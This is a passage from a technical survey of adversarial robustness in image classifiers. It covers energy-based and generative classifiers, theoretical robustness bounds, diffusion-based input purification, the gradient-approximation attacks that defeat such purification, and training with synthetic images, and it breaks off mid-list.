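Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, write that JEM was originally claimed to be about as robust as adversarial training. When they retested the published model with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, its accuracy fell from 92.90% to 6.11%. They cite another group whose implementation kept 9.29%, and Jiang and colleagues measured 4.28% under AutoAttack. JEM is therefore only slightly more robust than an ordinary network, which keeps almost no accuracy under attack.

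Zhu and colleagues explained why adversarially trained classifiers can generate recognisable images, although they are not trained to do so. An attack searches near each real image for points where the energy of the image with its correct label is high, and training then lowers the energy there. This produces a smooth, low-energy region around each real image, which a generator also needs. Training an ordinary classifier on images with strong random noise had a similar but weaker effect.

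JEAT, a method based on this, looks for altered images with high energy and trains the network to model them jointly with their labels. Accuracy under the same PGD attack rose from JEM's 6.11% to 30.55%, while clean accuracy dropped to 85.16%.

EB-JDAT, the method of Jiang and colleagues, models clean and attacked images together. With x̃ for an attacked version of x, it splits the joint probability into three parts:

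p(x, x̃, y) = p(y | x̃, x) · p(x̃ | x) · p(x)

The first part is ordinary adversarial training. For the second, the method changes the image in five steps towards higher energy, within the 8/255 budget, then trains the network to reduce the energy difference between the attacked image and the original. The third is the generative term from JEM. The table shows the paper's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

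| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% |
| JEM++ (a later variant of JEM) | 93.7% | 41.1% |
| JEAT | 85.2% | 28.4% |
| Best adversarial training without generated images | 87.7% | 55.5% |
| EB-JDAT | 90.4% | 66.1% |

The paper's summary gives EB-JDAT 68.76% under AutoAttack, but in its detailed results that is the figure for PGD.

JEM++ is the best evidence in the table that generative training can help, since it reached 41% without training on attacked images. But JEM, which has the same objective, reached only 4%, so the details of training must matter a lot.

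The success of EB-JDAT owes little to modelling the images themselves. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of it with some of the three parts left out:

| Parts of the objective | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial classification only | 88.95% | 62.96% |
| With attacked images modelled | 89.84% | 64.69% |
| With clean images modelled too | 90.37% | 64.61% |

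Adding p(x) improved clean accuracy and the quality of generated images, but not robustness. Modelling the attacked images added less than two percentage points, though it also stopped training from collapsing. The version with no generative part already beat the best published adversarial training method by more than seven points, so most of EB-JDAT's lead seems to come from other features of the training. The attacks were standard ones, and attacks designed for this defence could still lower the figures.

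Jiang and colleagues also measured how much attacks raised an image's energy. The average rise was 10.18 for an ordinary network, 5.93 for JEM, between 1.0 and 1.5 for two adversarially trained networks, and 0.89 for EB-JDAT. They take this as a sign that closing the energy gap between clean and attacked images makes a classifier robust. Part of this link may follow from how energy is defined. If the energy is that of the image with its correct label, as in their accompanying plots, it equals minus the logit for that label, and an attack that barely lowers this logit will usually fail.

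Attacked images are also harder to reject with a likelihood threshold when their energy rises only slightly. EB-JDAT trains the network to make them as probable as the originals, so an attack that changes the label may barely change the energy.

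## Whether a perfect generative model would be robust

The classifiers described so far all modelled their data imperfectly, so their failures do not show whether a perfect model would resist attack. If it would, better density models might eventually solve the problem; otherwise, the vulnerability lies in the data and better modelling cannot remove it. Researchers study the question with artificial data, whose true density they know. Applying Bayes' rule to the true densities gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the most accurate possible on unaltered inputs but not necessarily the most robust.

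### A perfect classifier and a small shift

Let each input be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). Class A has mean (1, 0.1) and class B has mean (−1, −0.1). In both classes the two numbers vary independently, x₁ with a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds in favour of A are

log p(x|A) − log p(x|B) = 2x₁ + 2000x₂

The Bayes-optimal classifier relies mainly on x₂, which separates the means by 20 standard deviations, while x₁ separates them by only two. It makes fewer than one mistake in 10²³ inputs. But the distance from A's mean to the boundary, where the log-odds are zero, is only

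(1 + 1000 × 0.1) / √(1 + 1000²) ≈ 0.101

The means are 2.01 apart, so an attacker has to cover only a twentieth of the distance between them.

A detector would catch this attack because the shifted input, near (1, −0.001), is about ten standard deviations from either mean. Its log-density is 51 nats below the peak, whereas real inputs average one nat below the peak with a standard deviation of one nat. But a larger shift can evade the detector. If its threshold is three standard deviations below the average log-density of real inputs, it accepts the input again after a shift of about 0.18, because the input then looks like a member of B. Evading the detector therefore requires almost twice the change, in line with Tramèr's factor of two.

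The vulnerability also depends on how we measure the change. If we replace x₂ by 100x₂, the classifier makes the same decisions, but the distance from A's mean to the boundary becomes 10.05. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) makes the general point that an invertible change of the inputs does not change the Bayes-optimal error rate but can change the error rate under attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses the mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the data for Gaussian classes, which it calls misalignment. Photographs vary very little in some directions, but that matters here only if the classes differ along those directions.

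A classifier that is less accurate on clean inputs can do better under attack. One that uses only x₁ gets 84% of them right, and an attacker with a budget of 0.15 lowers this only to 80%. The same attacker reduces the Bayes-optimal classifier's accuracy to almost zero.

If the means differed only in x₂, there would be no such alternative. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 could move nearly all inputs of both classes to the same points, and no classifier could do much better than guessing. Dohmatob (2020) derives lower bounds on the error of any classifier under attack. These bounds depend only on the geometry of the classes. A more complicated boundary would not help. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that when the means of two Gaussian classes differ along the directions of least variance, the classifiers that best resist ℓ2 attacks are linear.

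### Equal and unequal spreads

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, give more general conditions. They model each class as a mixture of Gaussians, each spread along a flat, low-dimensional surface with a little noise σ in the remaining directions. If all the Gaussians have the same spread along their surfaces and the same σ, then as σ shrinks towards zero, almost every input is at least d/2 from the Bayes-optimal boundary, where d is the smallest distance between surfaces of different classes. In the limit, the Bayes-optimal classifier gives each input the label of the nearest surface, so it has the same guarantee as a classifier that compares distances.

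The example above closely fits these conditions. Its surfaces are the lines x₂ = 0.1 and x₂ = −0.1, so d is 0.2 and the theorem guarantees robustness only to changes smaller than 0.1. The theorem does not ensure that d is large enough to be useful.

The theorem for unequal spreads is a stronger argument against robustness. If one class has almost no variance in some direction and the other class varies in every direction, nearly every input of the narrow class is arbitrarily close to the boundary. For example, let x be a single number with mean 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.01 in A and 1 in B. The boundary is at ±0.030, so a shift of about 0.03 makes the Bayes-optimal classifier label an A as B, although that classifier is wrong on only 1.3% of clean inputs. A likelihood threshold would not reject the shifted input, because it is close to the centre of B, where B's density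 is highest.

Whether such an input is an adversarial example depends on what determines the true label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses a ground-truth labelling that the Bayes-optimal classifier matches wherever data occur. If the data cover every possible input, this classifier has no adversarial examples. Richardson and Weiss instead count any change of prediction as adversarial. By the first standard, an input of 0.04 is a B, since most inputs with that value come from B. By the usual definition, it is adversarial if a person sees no difference between it and the original A, but in that case the person's judgement does not follow the density.

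To test their theory on images, Richardson and Weiss fitted these mixtures to real faces and digits and sampled new images from them. This gave them 15 realistic but blurry datasets with known densities, such as men versus women or smiling versus unsmiling faces. In the symmetric version, every Gaussian had the same small noise. In the asymmetric version, each class also had one Gaussian that produced roughly average faces covered in strong noise. Fooling the Bayes-optimal classifier for men and women took a mean ℓ2 change of 3.3 in the symmetric version, which visibly altered the face, but only 0.9 in the asymmetric version, which was almost imperceptible.

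They then trained other classifiers on the symmetric data. For smiling faces, the mean change needed to flip the classification was 3.14 for the Bayes-optimal classifier and 0.86 for a convolutional network. The network was more fragile than the Bayes-optimal classifier on all 15 datasets, and training on up to a million images did not help. A support vector machine that compares inputs with stored training examples needed a change of 2.23. A fairly robust classifier could therefore be learned from the same data, so the network's fragility in these cases came from how it learned.

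That is encouraging for generative classifiers, because an exact density model would have been robust on the symmetric datasets. But Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that real data may contain asymmetries. They also apply their theorem to classifiers like ABS and conclude that these would be arbitrarily vulnerable on strongly asymmetric data, even with the true model of each class. The asymmetry in their experiment came from a component that produced noisy images unlike real photographs, so the experiment does not show how common the problem is in practice.

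### Almost perfect is not enough

Even where a perfect model would be robust, an almost perfect one may not be. Fetaya and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. Write U(a, b) for the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the origin is between a and b, in d dimensions. The true distributions p and the model q are

p(x|0) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1 + Δ)

p(x|1) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3)

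q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ)

q(x|1) = p(x|1)

The classes are equally common. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and nearly all of class 1 lies much further out. A small fraction of each class lies inside the ball. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly, but for class 0 it spreads the probability evenly over the ball and the shell.

Take d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, with Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.000001. Volume grows with the 784th power of the radius, so the ball and shell together have 1.1⁷⁸⁴, or about 2.8 × 10³², times the volume of the ball alone. The model therefore puts almost none of class 0 inside the ball, where one member in a thousand really lies. For an input inside the ball, Bayes' rule gives

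p(0|x) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) ≈ 99.9%

q(0|x) = 1 / (1 + λ₂ · 1.1⁷⁸⁴) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻²⁷

The true answer is almost certainly class 0, and the model is almost certain of class 1.

This mistake barely affects the model's likelihood score. The model underestimates class 0's density in the ball by a factor of 2.8 × 10²⁹, but only for one class 0 input in a thousand. The divergence, which measures how much average log-likelihood the model loses compared with the truth, is

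KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ [ λ₁ log(λ₁ · 1.1⁷⁸⁴) + (1 − λ₁) log(1 − λ₁) ] ≈ ½ [ 0.0678 − 0.0010 ] ≈ 0.033 nats

That is 0.00006 bits per dimension, far too small to notice in the scores papers report. The divergence in the other direction, KL(q‖p), is even smaller, at 0.0005 nats. The model also classifies 99.95% of inputs correctly.

But an attacker can fool the model on nearly half of all inputs. Any class 0 input in the shell is at most 0.1 from the ball, so the attacker moves it straight towards the origin until it is inside the ball. Its true class is still 0, but the model confidently labels it 1. Its likelihood under the model also rises by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁶, so a threshold that rejects improbable inputs accepts it.

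The model makes confident mistakes only in a tiny region here, but in high dimensions the space within a short distance of a tiny region can be enormous. An attacker may therefore find a mistake nearby more often than people usually expect with a good density model. In two dimensions, extending the radius of the ball by 0.1 increases its area by only 21%. In 20 dimensions, with the other settings unchanged, the ball would make up 15% of the total volume, and the model would label inputs inside it correctly.

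The theorem covers any positive limit ε on both divergences, any shift Δ and any required level of confidence 1 − δ. The construction needs a value of λ₁ that satisfies

((1 − δ)/δ)² / (1 + Δ)ᵈ < λ₁ < ε / ( d log(1 + Δ) )

As d grows, the left side shrinks exponentially and the right side shrinks only in proportion to 1/d, so a suitable value exists once d is large enough.

The attacks are undetectable only by a test for low likelihood. About 0.05% of real inputs lie inside the ball, and all of them have a higher likelihood than any input outside it. A detector that also rejected the highest likelihoods could therefore catch all of these attacks while rejecting very few real inputs.

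Fetaya and colleagues chose both the data and the model by hand. Photographs do not fill balls and shells uniformly, and the proof does not show that training would produce such a model. It does show that a small divergence does not guarantee a robust classifier. Because the construction depends on the data's geometry, they ask whether the susceptibility comes from the model or from the data. In this example a perfect model would resist the attack because it labels the ball correctly, so the vulnerability comes from a minor modelling error, which the geometry makes widespread.

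### Adversarial spheres

The counterexample was a response to an earlier study of artificial data, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. The researchers then ran PGD, moving the point back onto its sphere after every step so that each altered input was still a valid data point with the same true label. The attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

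They also proved that this is almost unavoidable for a classifier that makes any mistakes on the sphere. If it misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

with Φ⁻¹ as in the robustness bound for VAEs. The farthest that mistakes can be from everything else is when they form a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions almost the whole surface is close to the equator, whichever point we call the pole. With n = 500, a cap with 1% of the surface begins only 0.10 above the equator. Doubling the average distance to a mistake would mean cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

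The bound does not apply to a perfect classifier. One with its boundary at radius 1.15 makes no mistakes and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network with a suitable structure, which reached a perfect solution with unlimited data but not with a million examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres.

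Because the adversarial examples lie on the sphere itself, Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a detector could not identify them. The first of Fetaya and colleagues' two objections is that a detector uses the model's density, not the true one. If a model assigns a point a low likelihood under the correct class without raising its likelihood under the other class, the total likelihood falls and the detector flags the point. The sphere experiments used discriminative networks, so they could not test this.

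Their other objection to the spheres example is that its two classes never overlap. A density model that mislabels part of a sphere must give probability to combinations of input and label that never occur, which makes KL(q‖p) infinite. (The paper swaps the two divergences here.) Such a model is far from perfect, so the example doesn't show whether a model with small divergences in both directions would be robust. Their counterexample, in which the classes overlap slightly, shows that such a model can still be vulnerable.

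The sphere bound also fits real images poorly. A sphere has the same spread in every direction, but MNIST varies far more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contained 1% of the digits, with an average distance of 6.59 from a digit to the region. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, the average distance to a mistake was only 1.3, so its errors could in principle have been much further away. They also found a region along a low-variance direction that contained only 0.01% of the digits but was at an average distance of just 0.084, for the same reason that x₂ was the weak point in the first example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

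### Data from a smooth generator

A different bound applies even to perfect classifiers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator g produces every image from a latent code z, drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. They also assume that the generator is smooth, which in the simplest version means that it stretches distances by at most a factor of L. If no class contains more than half the images, then for any classifier

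P( distance to a different label ≤ η ) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp( −η² / 2L² )

At η = 2L the right side is 83%. The proof works in the latent space, where the classifier's boundary divides the codes into classes. With two equal classes, a straight boundary through the centre keeps codes as far from it as possible, and even then 95% of them are within a distance of 2 of the boundary. Because the generator is smooth, codes that are 2 apart produce images at most 2L apart.

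If we scale the images so that their average norm matches that of the codes, about √d, then with L = 1 this change is 20% of the norm for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The generator can also produce the altered image, so a detector cannot reject it for lying outside the range of real images.

The bound also applies to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust to small changes, then no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images. An obvious explanation is that images of different classes may not be connected. A generator that uses a different function for each class can jump from cats to airplanes, and the bound becomes much weaker if small changes in the latent code can cause large jumps in the image.

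In experiments with a generative adversarial network and 100-number codes, the bound was far above the robustness of existing classifiers. It implied that changing a generated CIFAR-10 image by at most 10% of its norm could change the label of at least a quarter of such images. The corresponding change for an adversarially trained network was about 0.2%, so the bound would allow a fiftyfold improvement. The argument still holds if the generator is slightly inaccurate, since Fawzi and colleagues prove a version in which the limit on the average distance grows only by the generator's error.

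They also prove that a perfect generator would help defend any classifier. The defence finds the generated image closest to the input and classifies that image instead. Suppose the nearest real image that the original classifier labels differently is at distance r. An attacker who can alter the input in any way must then move it at least r/2 to change the defended classifier's label. This guarantee requires the search to find the closest image, as in ABS.

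Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, allow a separate generator for each class. If a classifier has an error rate of at least α in every class, its robust accuracy against changes of size ε is at most about

1 − Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L )

When α = 5% and ε = L, the limit is 74%. The limit approaches 100% as α approaches zero, so, like the bound for spheres, it does not constrain a perfect classifier.

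They estimated L for two image generators, one trained on MNIST and one on ImageNet, and trained robust classifiers on the generated images. The table compares the limit with the best accuracy measured under PGD.

| Generated images | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, theoretical limit | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| MNIST, best classifier | 94.8% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, theoretical limit | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
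| Ten ImageNet classes, best classifier | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

The estimates of L came from random sampling, which tends to underestimate L and so makes the limit too strict. The true gap is therefore probably wider, and the bound does not explain why these classifiers fail. Even so, better classifiers may not exist, because the limit may be far above what any classifier can achieve.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples among the images that the generators could produce. The classifiers were much more robust to these attacks than to unrestricted ones, which supports premise 1, at least for generated images. But the restricted search is harder to run and may have missed some examples. The earlier tests with an approximate manifold also had the opposite result.

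Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results that claims of inevitable adversarial examples do not apply to real image distributions. But their test images came from generative adversarial networks and may lack much of the variety of real photographs, including any narrow directions or uneven spreads that would make even a perfect classifier fragile.

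## Generative models as aids to ordinary classifiers

A classifier can benefit from a generative model without being generative itself. The defence that Fawzi and colleagues analysed leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged and uses a generator only to clean the classifier's input, a strategy known as purification. Other researchers use generative models during training, to supply extra images or internal features for the classifier to imitate.

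### Cleaning the input

Purification relies on premise 1. If adversarial examples lie where real data are rare, moving an image back towards the real data should undo the attack, and any classifier can then label the result. PixelDefend, the defence that Song and colleagues built on PixelCNN, aims for the most probable image x* near the input x:

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

An exact solution is out of reach, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the image less probable. Song and colleagues therefore rebuild the image one colour value at a time:

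1. Let PixelCNN compute the probability of each of the 256 possible values, given the values already chosen.
2. Pick the most probable value within 16 levels of the original one.
3. Move on to the next value, row by row.

The limit of 16 is twice the attacker's budget of 8. A much higher limit would turn every input into the same most probable image. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack tested, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

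Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) uses a generative adversarial network. It uses gradient descent to search for a latent code z whose image G(z) is close to the input, then classifies G(z) instead of the input.

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model:

1. Mix the input with Gaussian noise up to a chosen level t, as in training.
2. Run the model's denoising process from that level back to a clean image.
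3. Give the clean image to an ordinary classifier.

The noise is meant to hide the perturbation. Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 is 0.063. The mixing shrinks the perturbation to 0.06 per value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, which hides the perturbation in any single pixel. But over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of 3.3, while the standard deviation of the noise along that direction is still 0.32. The noise alone therefore does not erase the perturbation, and the denoiser has to remove the rest. A higher noise level hides more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the picture.

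### Attacking through the cleaning step

Song and colleagues thought the whole system would be difficult to attack. When they differentiated through PixelCNN's entire computation, the gradient vanished and the attack left the images unchanged. Running it on 100 images took about ten hours.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, avoided that computation. Write g for the cleaning step, f for the classifier and L for its loss. Because g(x) looks much like x, the attacker can pretend that g changes nothing, but only when computing the gradient:

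∇ₓ L( f(g(x)), y ) ≈ ∇ᵤ L( f(u), y ) at u = g(x)

At each step, the attacker cleans the current image with the real g, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses it to update the uncleaned image. The gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to work over many steps. This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which in general replaces a step that is hard to differentiate with any similar differentiable function. The real step must stay in the forward computation. When Athalye and colleagues replaced PixelDefend there too, the attack did not work at all.

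An attack using BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, consistent with the result of Uesato and colleagues. Placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

Random cleaning steps call for a second technique, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker averages the gradient over k random draws ξ:

∇ₓ E[ L( f(g(x, ξ)), y ) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( f(g(x, ξᵢ)), y )

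The random error of this average is inversely proportional to the square root of k, so ten draws cut it to about a third and a hundred draws to a tenth.

An attacker can target a defence that runs an optimisation loop by searching only among images that the loop should leave unchanged. Against Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues searched for latent codes whose images were close to a real digit but fooled the classifier. Such codes exist, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would return the adversarial image unchanged and have 0% accuracy. This counts against premise 1, at least for generated images, but does not contradict Fawzi and colleagues' guarantee, which covers only changes below a certain size.

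The real Defense-GAN does not return these images unchanged, because its search is imprecise. A BPDA attack on it succeeded for only 45% of MNIST digits. Its remaining accuracy therefore comes at least partly from errors in its search, rather than from how well the generator models digits.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
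- An attack without gradients beats one with them.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist of signs misses some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise.

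### Re-evaluations of DiffPure

DiffPure is random and takes up to 100 denoising steps per image. The simplest form of BPDA, which computes gradients as if the cleaning step did nothing, suits it poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression leave clean images almost unchanged, while diffusion purifiers alter them substantially. For diffusion purifiers, this approximation therefore gives a misleading gradient.

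Computing exact gradients takes a lot of memory because the program normally stores every intermediate result. In an example from *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), tracking five denoising steps of a 2 GB model took up to 25 GB. DiffPure uses the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient. But according to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), this method is inadequate for measuring robustness because the result depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) had already questioned whether the usual attacks, often designed with adversarial training in mind, were the most effective against purification.

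Gradient checkpointing solved the memory problem by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others when needed. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, combined it with 200 PGD steps and an average over ten random draws. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, this attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53% at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and from 80.60% to 75.59% at 0.5 in ℓ2. The sampling error with 512 images is about two percentage points, far less than the ℓ∞ drop.

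The two new figures come from different noise levels:

| DiffPure noise level | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% |
| 0.125 | 87.5% | 40.6% | 75.6% |

The best setting thus depends on the attack, which a defender does not know beforehand.

*ADBM* (2024) reports a similar re-evaluation, with robust accuracy between 41% and 46% in four configurations. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a smaller test in which approximate and exact gradients gave very different results. The researchers first trained a network to imitate a diffusion purifier and used it for BPDA. This took about 2,000 GPU hours, and the attack failed, probably because the network did not reproduce the purifier's randomness. They then computed exact gradients through a weaker purifier with only nine steps. Of 64 images initially classified correctly with this purifier, only 14.1%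 were still classified correctly after 100 PGD steps.

Chen and colleagues observed that the attacks could not make the diffusion model produce a picture of a different class, but that some of the perturbation survived purification. They concluded that the downstream classifier was largely to blame. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports the observation, finding that purification usually weakens or redirects a perturbation without restoring the original image.

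However, the choice of cleaning step also matters. In Chen and colleagues' tests, likelihood maximisation, another diffusion-based step, kept 71.68% accuracy with the same kind of classifier. The attack on this step used BPDA instead of exact gradients, so the true gap between the two cleaning steps may be smaller.

Evaluation was still a problem in 2026. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with EOT is stronger, but it uses AutoAttack with exact gradients so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacks purifiers that clean web pages before an AI agent reads them. Its attack differentiates through every denoising step, but running it longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points. With a budget of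 128/255, two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. That budget is enough to turn any page flat grey, so the attack may still miss adversarial examples.

### Cleaning embeddings

In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) clean an image's CLIP embedding instead of its pixels. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Before this comparison, the simplest version of their method moves the image's embedding towards that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a", without using a generative model. They claim 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier method.

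Such a large improvement needs independent confirmation. An attacker could defeat the method by matching the embedding of a clean image from another class, as with the VGG features in Li and colleagues' hybrid.

Zhang and colleagues chose embeddings over pixels partly because pixel likelihoods worked badly. They attacked CLIP on 512 ImageNet pictures, and a modern diffusion model assigned similar likelihoods to the clean and attacked versions. Song and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference using PixelCNN on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different datasets, attacks and models, but the newer result weakens the case for premise 2 and for cleaning images by raising their pixel likelihood.

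### Cleaning with a guarantee

Denoised smoothing turns purification into a certified defence. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. If the correct label wins a share p of the votes, above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in ℓ2 can alter the result. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. The program has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. A better attack cannot break it, since the proof does not depend on any attack failing.

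The guarantee covers small ℓ2 changes much better than it covers changes within the usual ℓ∞ budget, which on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. To certify that distance with σ = 1, the classifier would have to give the correct label in 96% of votes, even though the noise would have a standard deviation equal to the full range of pixel values.

In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) apply this method without the classifier's training data. Their denoiser is the part of a text-to-image model that enlarges small pictures, which they expected to preserve the original content better than a part that generates pictures from scratch. They then fine-tune the denoiser and the classifier on a few pictures generated from the class names.

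### Synthetic images for adversarial training

Purification has to run for every prediction, but a generative model can instead be used only during training. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, so their robust accuracy on test images falls while the training loss keeps improving. Extra training images reduce this overfitting, and a diffusion model can generate millions of them.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares several networks trained this way. One network adversarially trained without synthetic images had 55.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. A different network reached 63.35% with one million synthetic images and 67.31% with 20 million. Training with 20 million images also lasted six times as long, but doubling the training time with one million images added only 0.6 percentage points,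 so most of the gain from one million to 20 million probably came from the additional images.

### Diffusion features

A diffusion model also builds up internal representations of a picture as it removes noise. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, used these features directly, in a design meant to avoid the cost of adversarial training:

1. Add a fixed amount of noise to the image.
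2. Pass it once through a frozen diffusion model that was trained without labels.
3. Take the activations from one block of the network and average them over neighbouring positions.
4. Train a small classifier, or head, on the result.

Their best head had 73% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% under AutoAttack, but only 44% under one of the PGD variants that AutoAttack normally includes and 39% under 20 ordinary PGD steps. Accuracy under a suite of attacks should never be higher than accuracy under one of the attacks in it, so the AutoAttack figure was unreliable.

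Huang and colleagues re-evaluated a similar head, which had scored 46.0% under AutoAttack. When they averaged gradients over the random noise, the score fell to 17.3%. They also trained a linear head on another diffusion model, fixing the noise to rule out false robustness. This head resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was not competitive with adversarial training.

Their own method uses diffusion features as a guide during adversarial training. For each training image, PGD produces an attacked version x̂. The classifier's internal representation of x̂ passes through a small projection network, giving a vector h(x̂). A frozen diffusion model receives the original image with a little noise, giving a second vector d(xₜ). Training then minimises

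L_AT − λ · cos( h(x̂), d(xₜ) )

where L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss and λ is 1.2. The second term rewards the classifier for representing an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original. On CIFAR-10 this adds about 4% to the training time and nothing to the cost of a prediction.

| Network and synthetic images | Clean accuracy, without → with features | AutoAttack, without → with features |
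|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, none | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 1 million | 91.1% → 92.3% | 63.4% → 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 20 million | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2, 50 million | 94.4% → 95.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, 4 million | 74.4% → 76.3% | 54.3% → 56.4% |

The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The gains in robustness are small compared with those from synthetic images, but clean accuracy also improved in every case. With one million synthetic images, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 69.2% under ℓ2 attacks, which the network had not been trained against.

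The resulting networks make deterministic predictions in a single pass, so they meet RobustBench's rules. DiffPure and the heads from Yagoda and colleagues do not, because they add random noise to each input. The 72.0% is the highest CIFAR-10 figure in Huang and colleagues' comparison, which covers selected methods rather than the whole leaderboard. It also exceeds the 66.1% reported for EB-JDAT, an energy-based method, although the two differ in architecture and training data.

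Huang and colleagues tested whether the benefit came only from exposure to noise by replacing the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify equally noisy images. Robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% achieved without any guide. Learning to model the images therefore seems to produce features that help an ordinary classifier resist attack, even though that classifier never computes a likelihood.

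## Classifiers built from diffusion models

A diffusion model can also label images without an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues, whose stronger attack had lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 44.53%, attributed most of the drop to the ordinary classifier that labels the cleaned images, so they replaced it with the diffusion model. Their Robust Diffusion Classifier had 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255 in ℓ∞, whereas the score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues, which also uses a diffusion model, had 0%.

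### Classifying by denoising

A diffusion model trained with labels predicts the noise in an image from the noisy image xₜ, the noise level t and a label y. The right label makes the prediction slightly better on average, because knowing that a picture shows a frog helps to separate the frog from the noise. A diffusion classifier uses this difference:

1. Mix the image x with Gaussian noise ε at level t to get xₜ.
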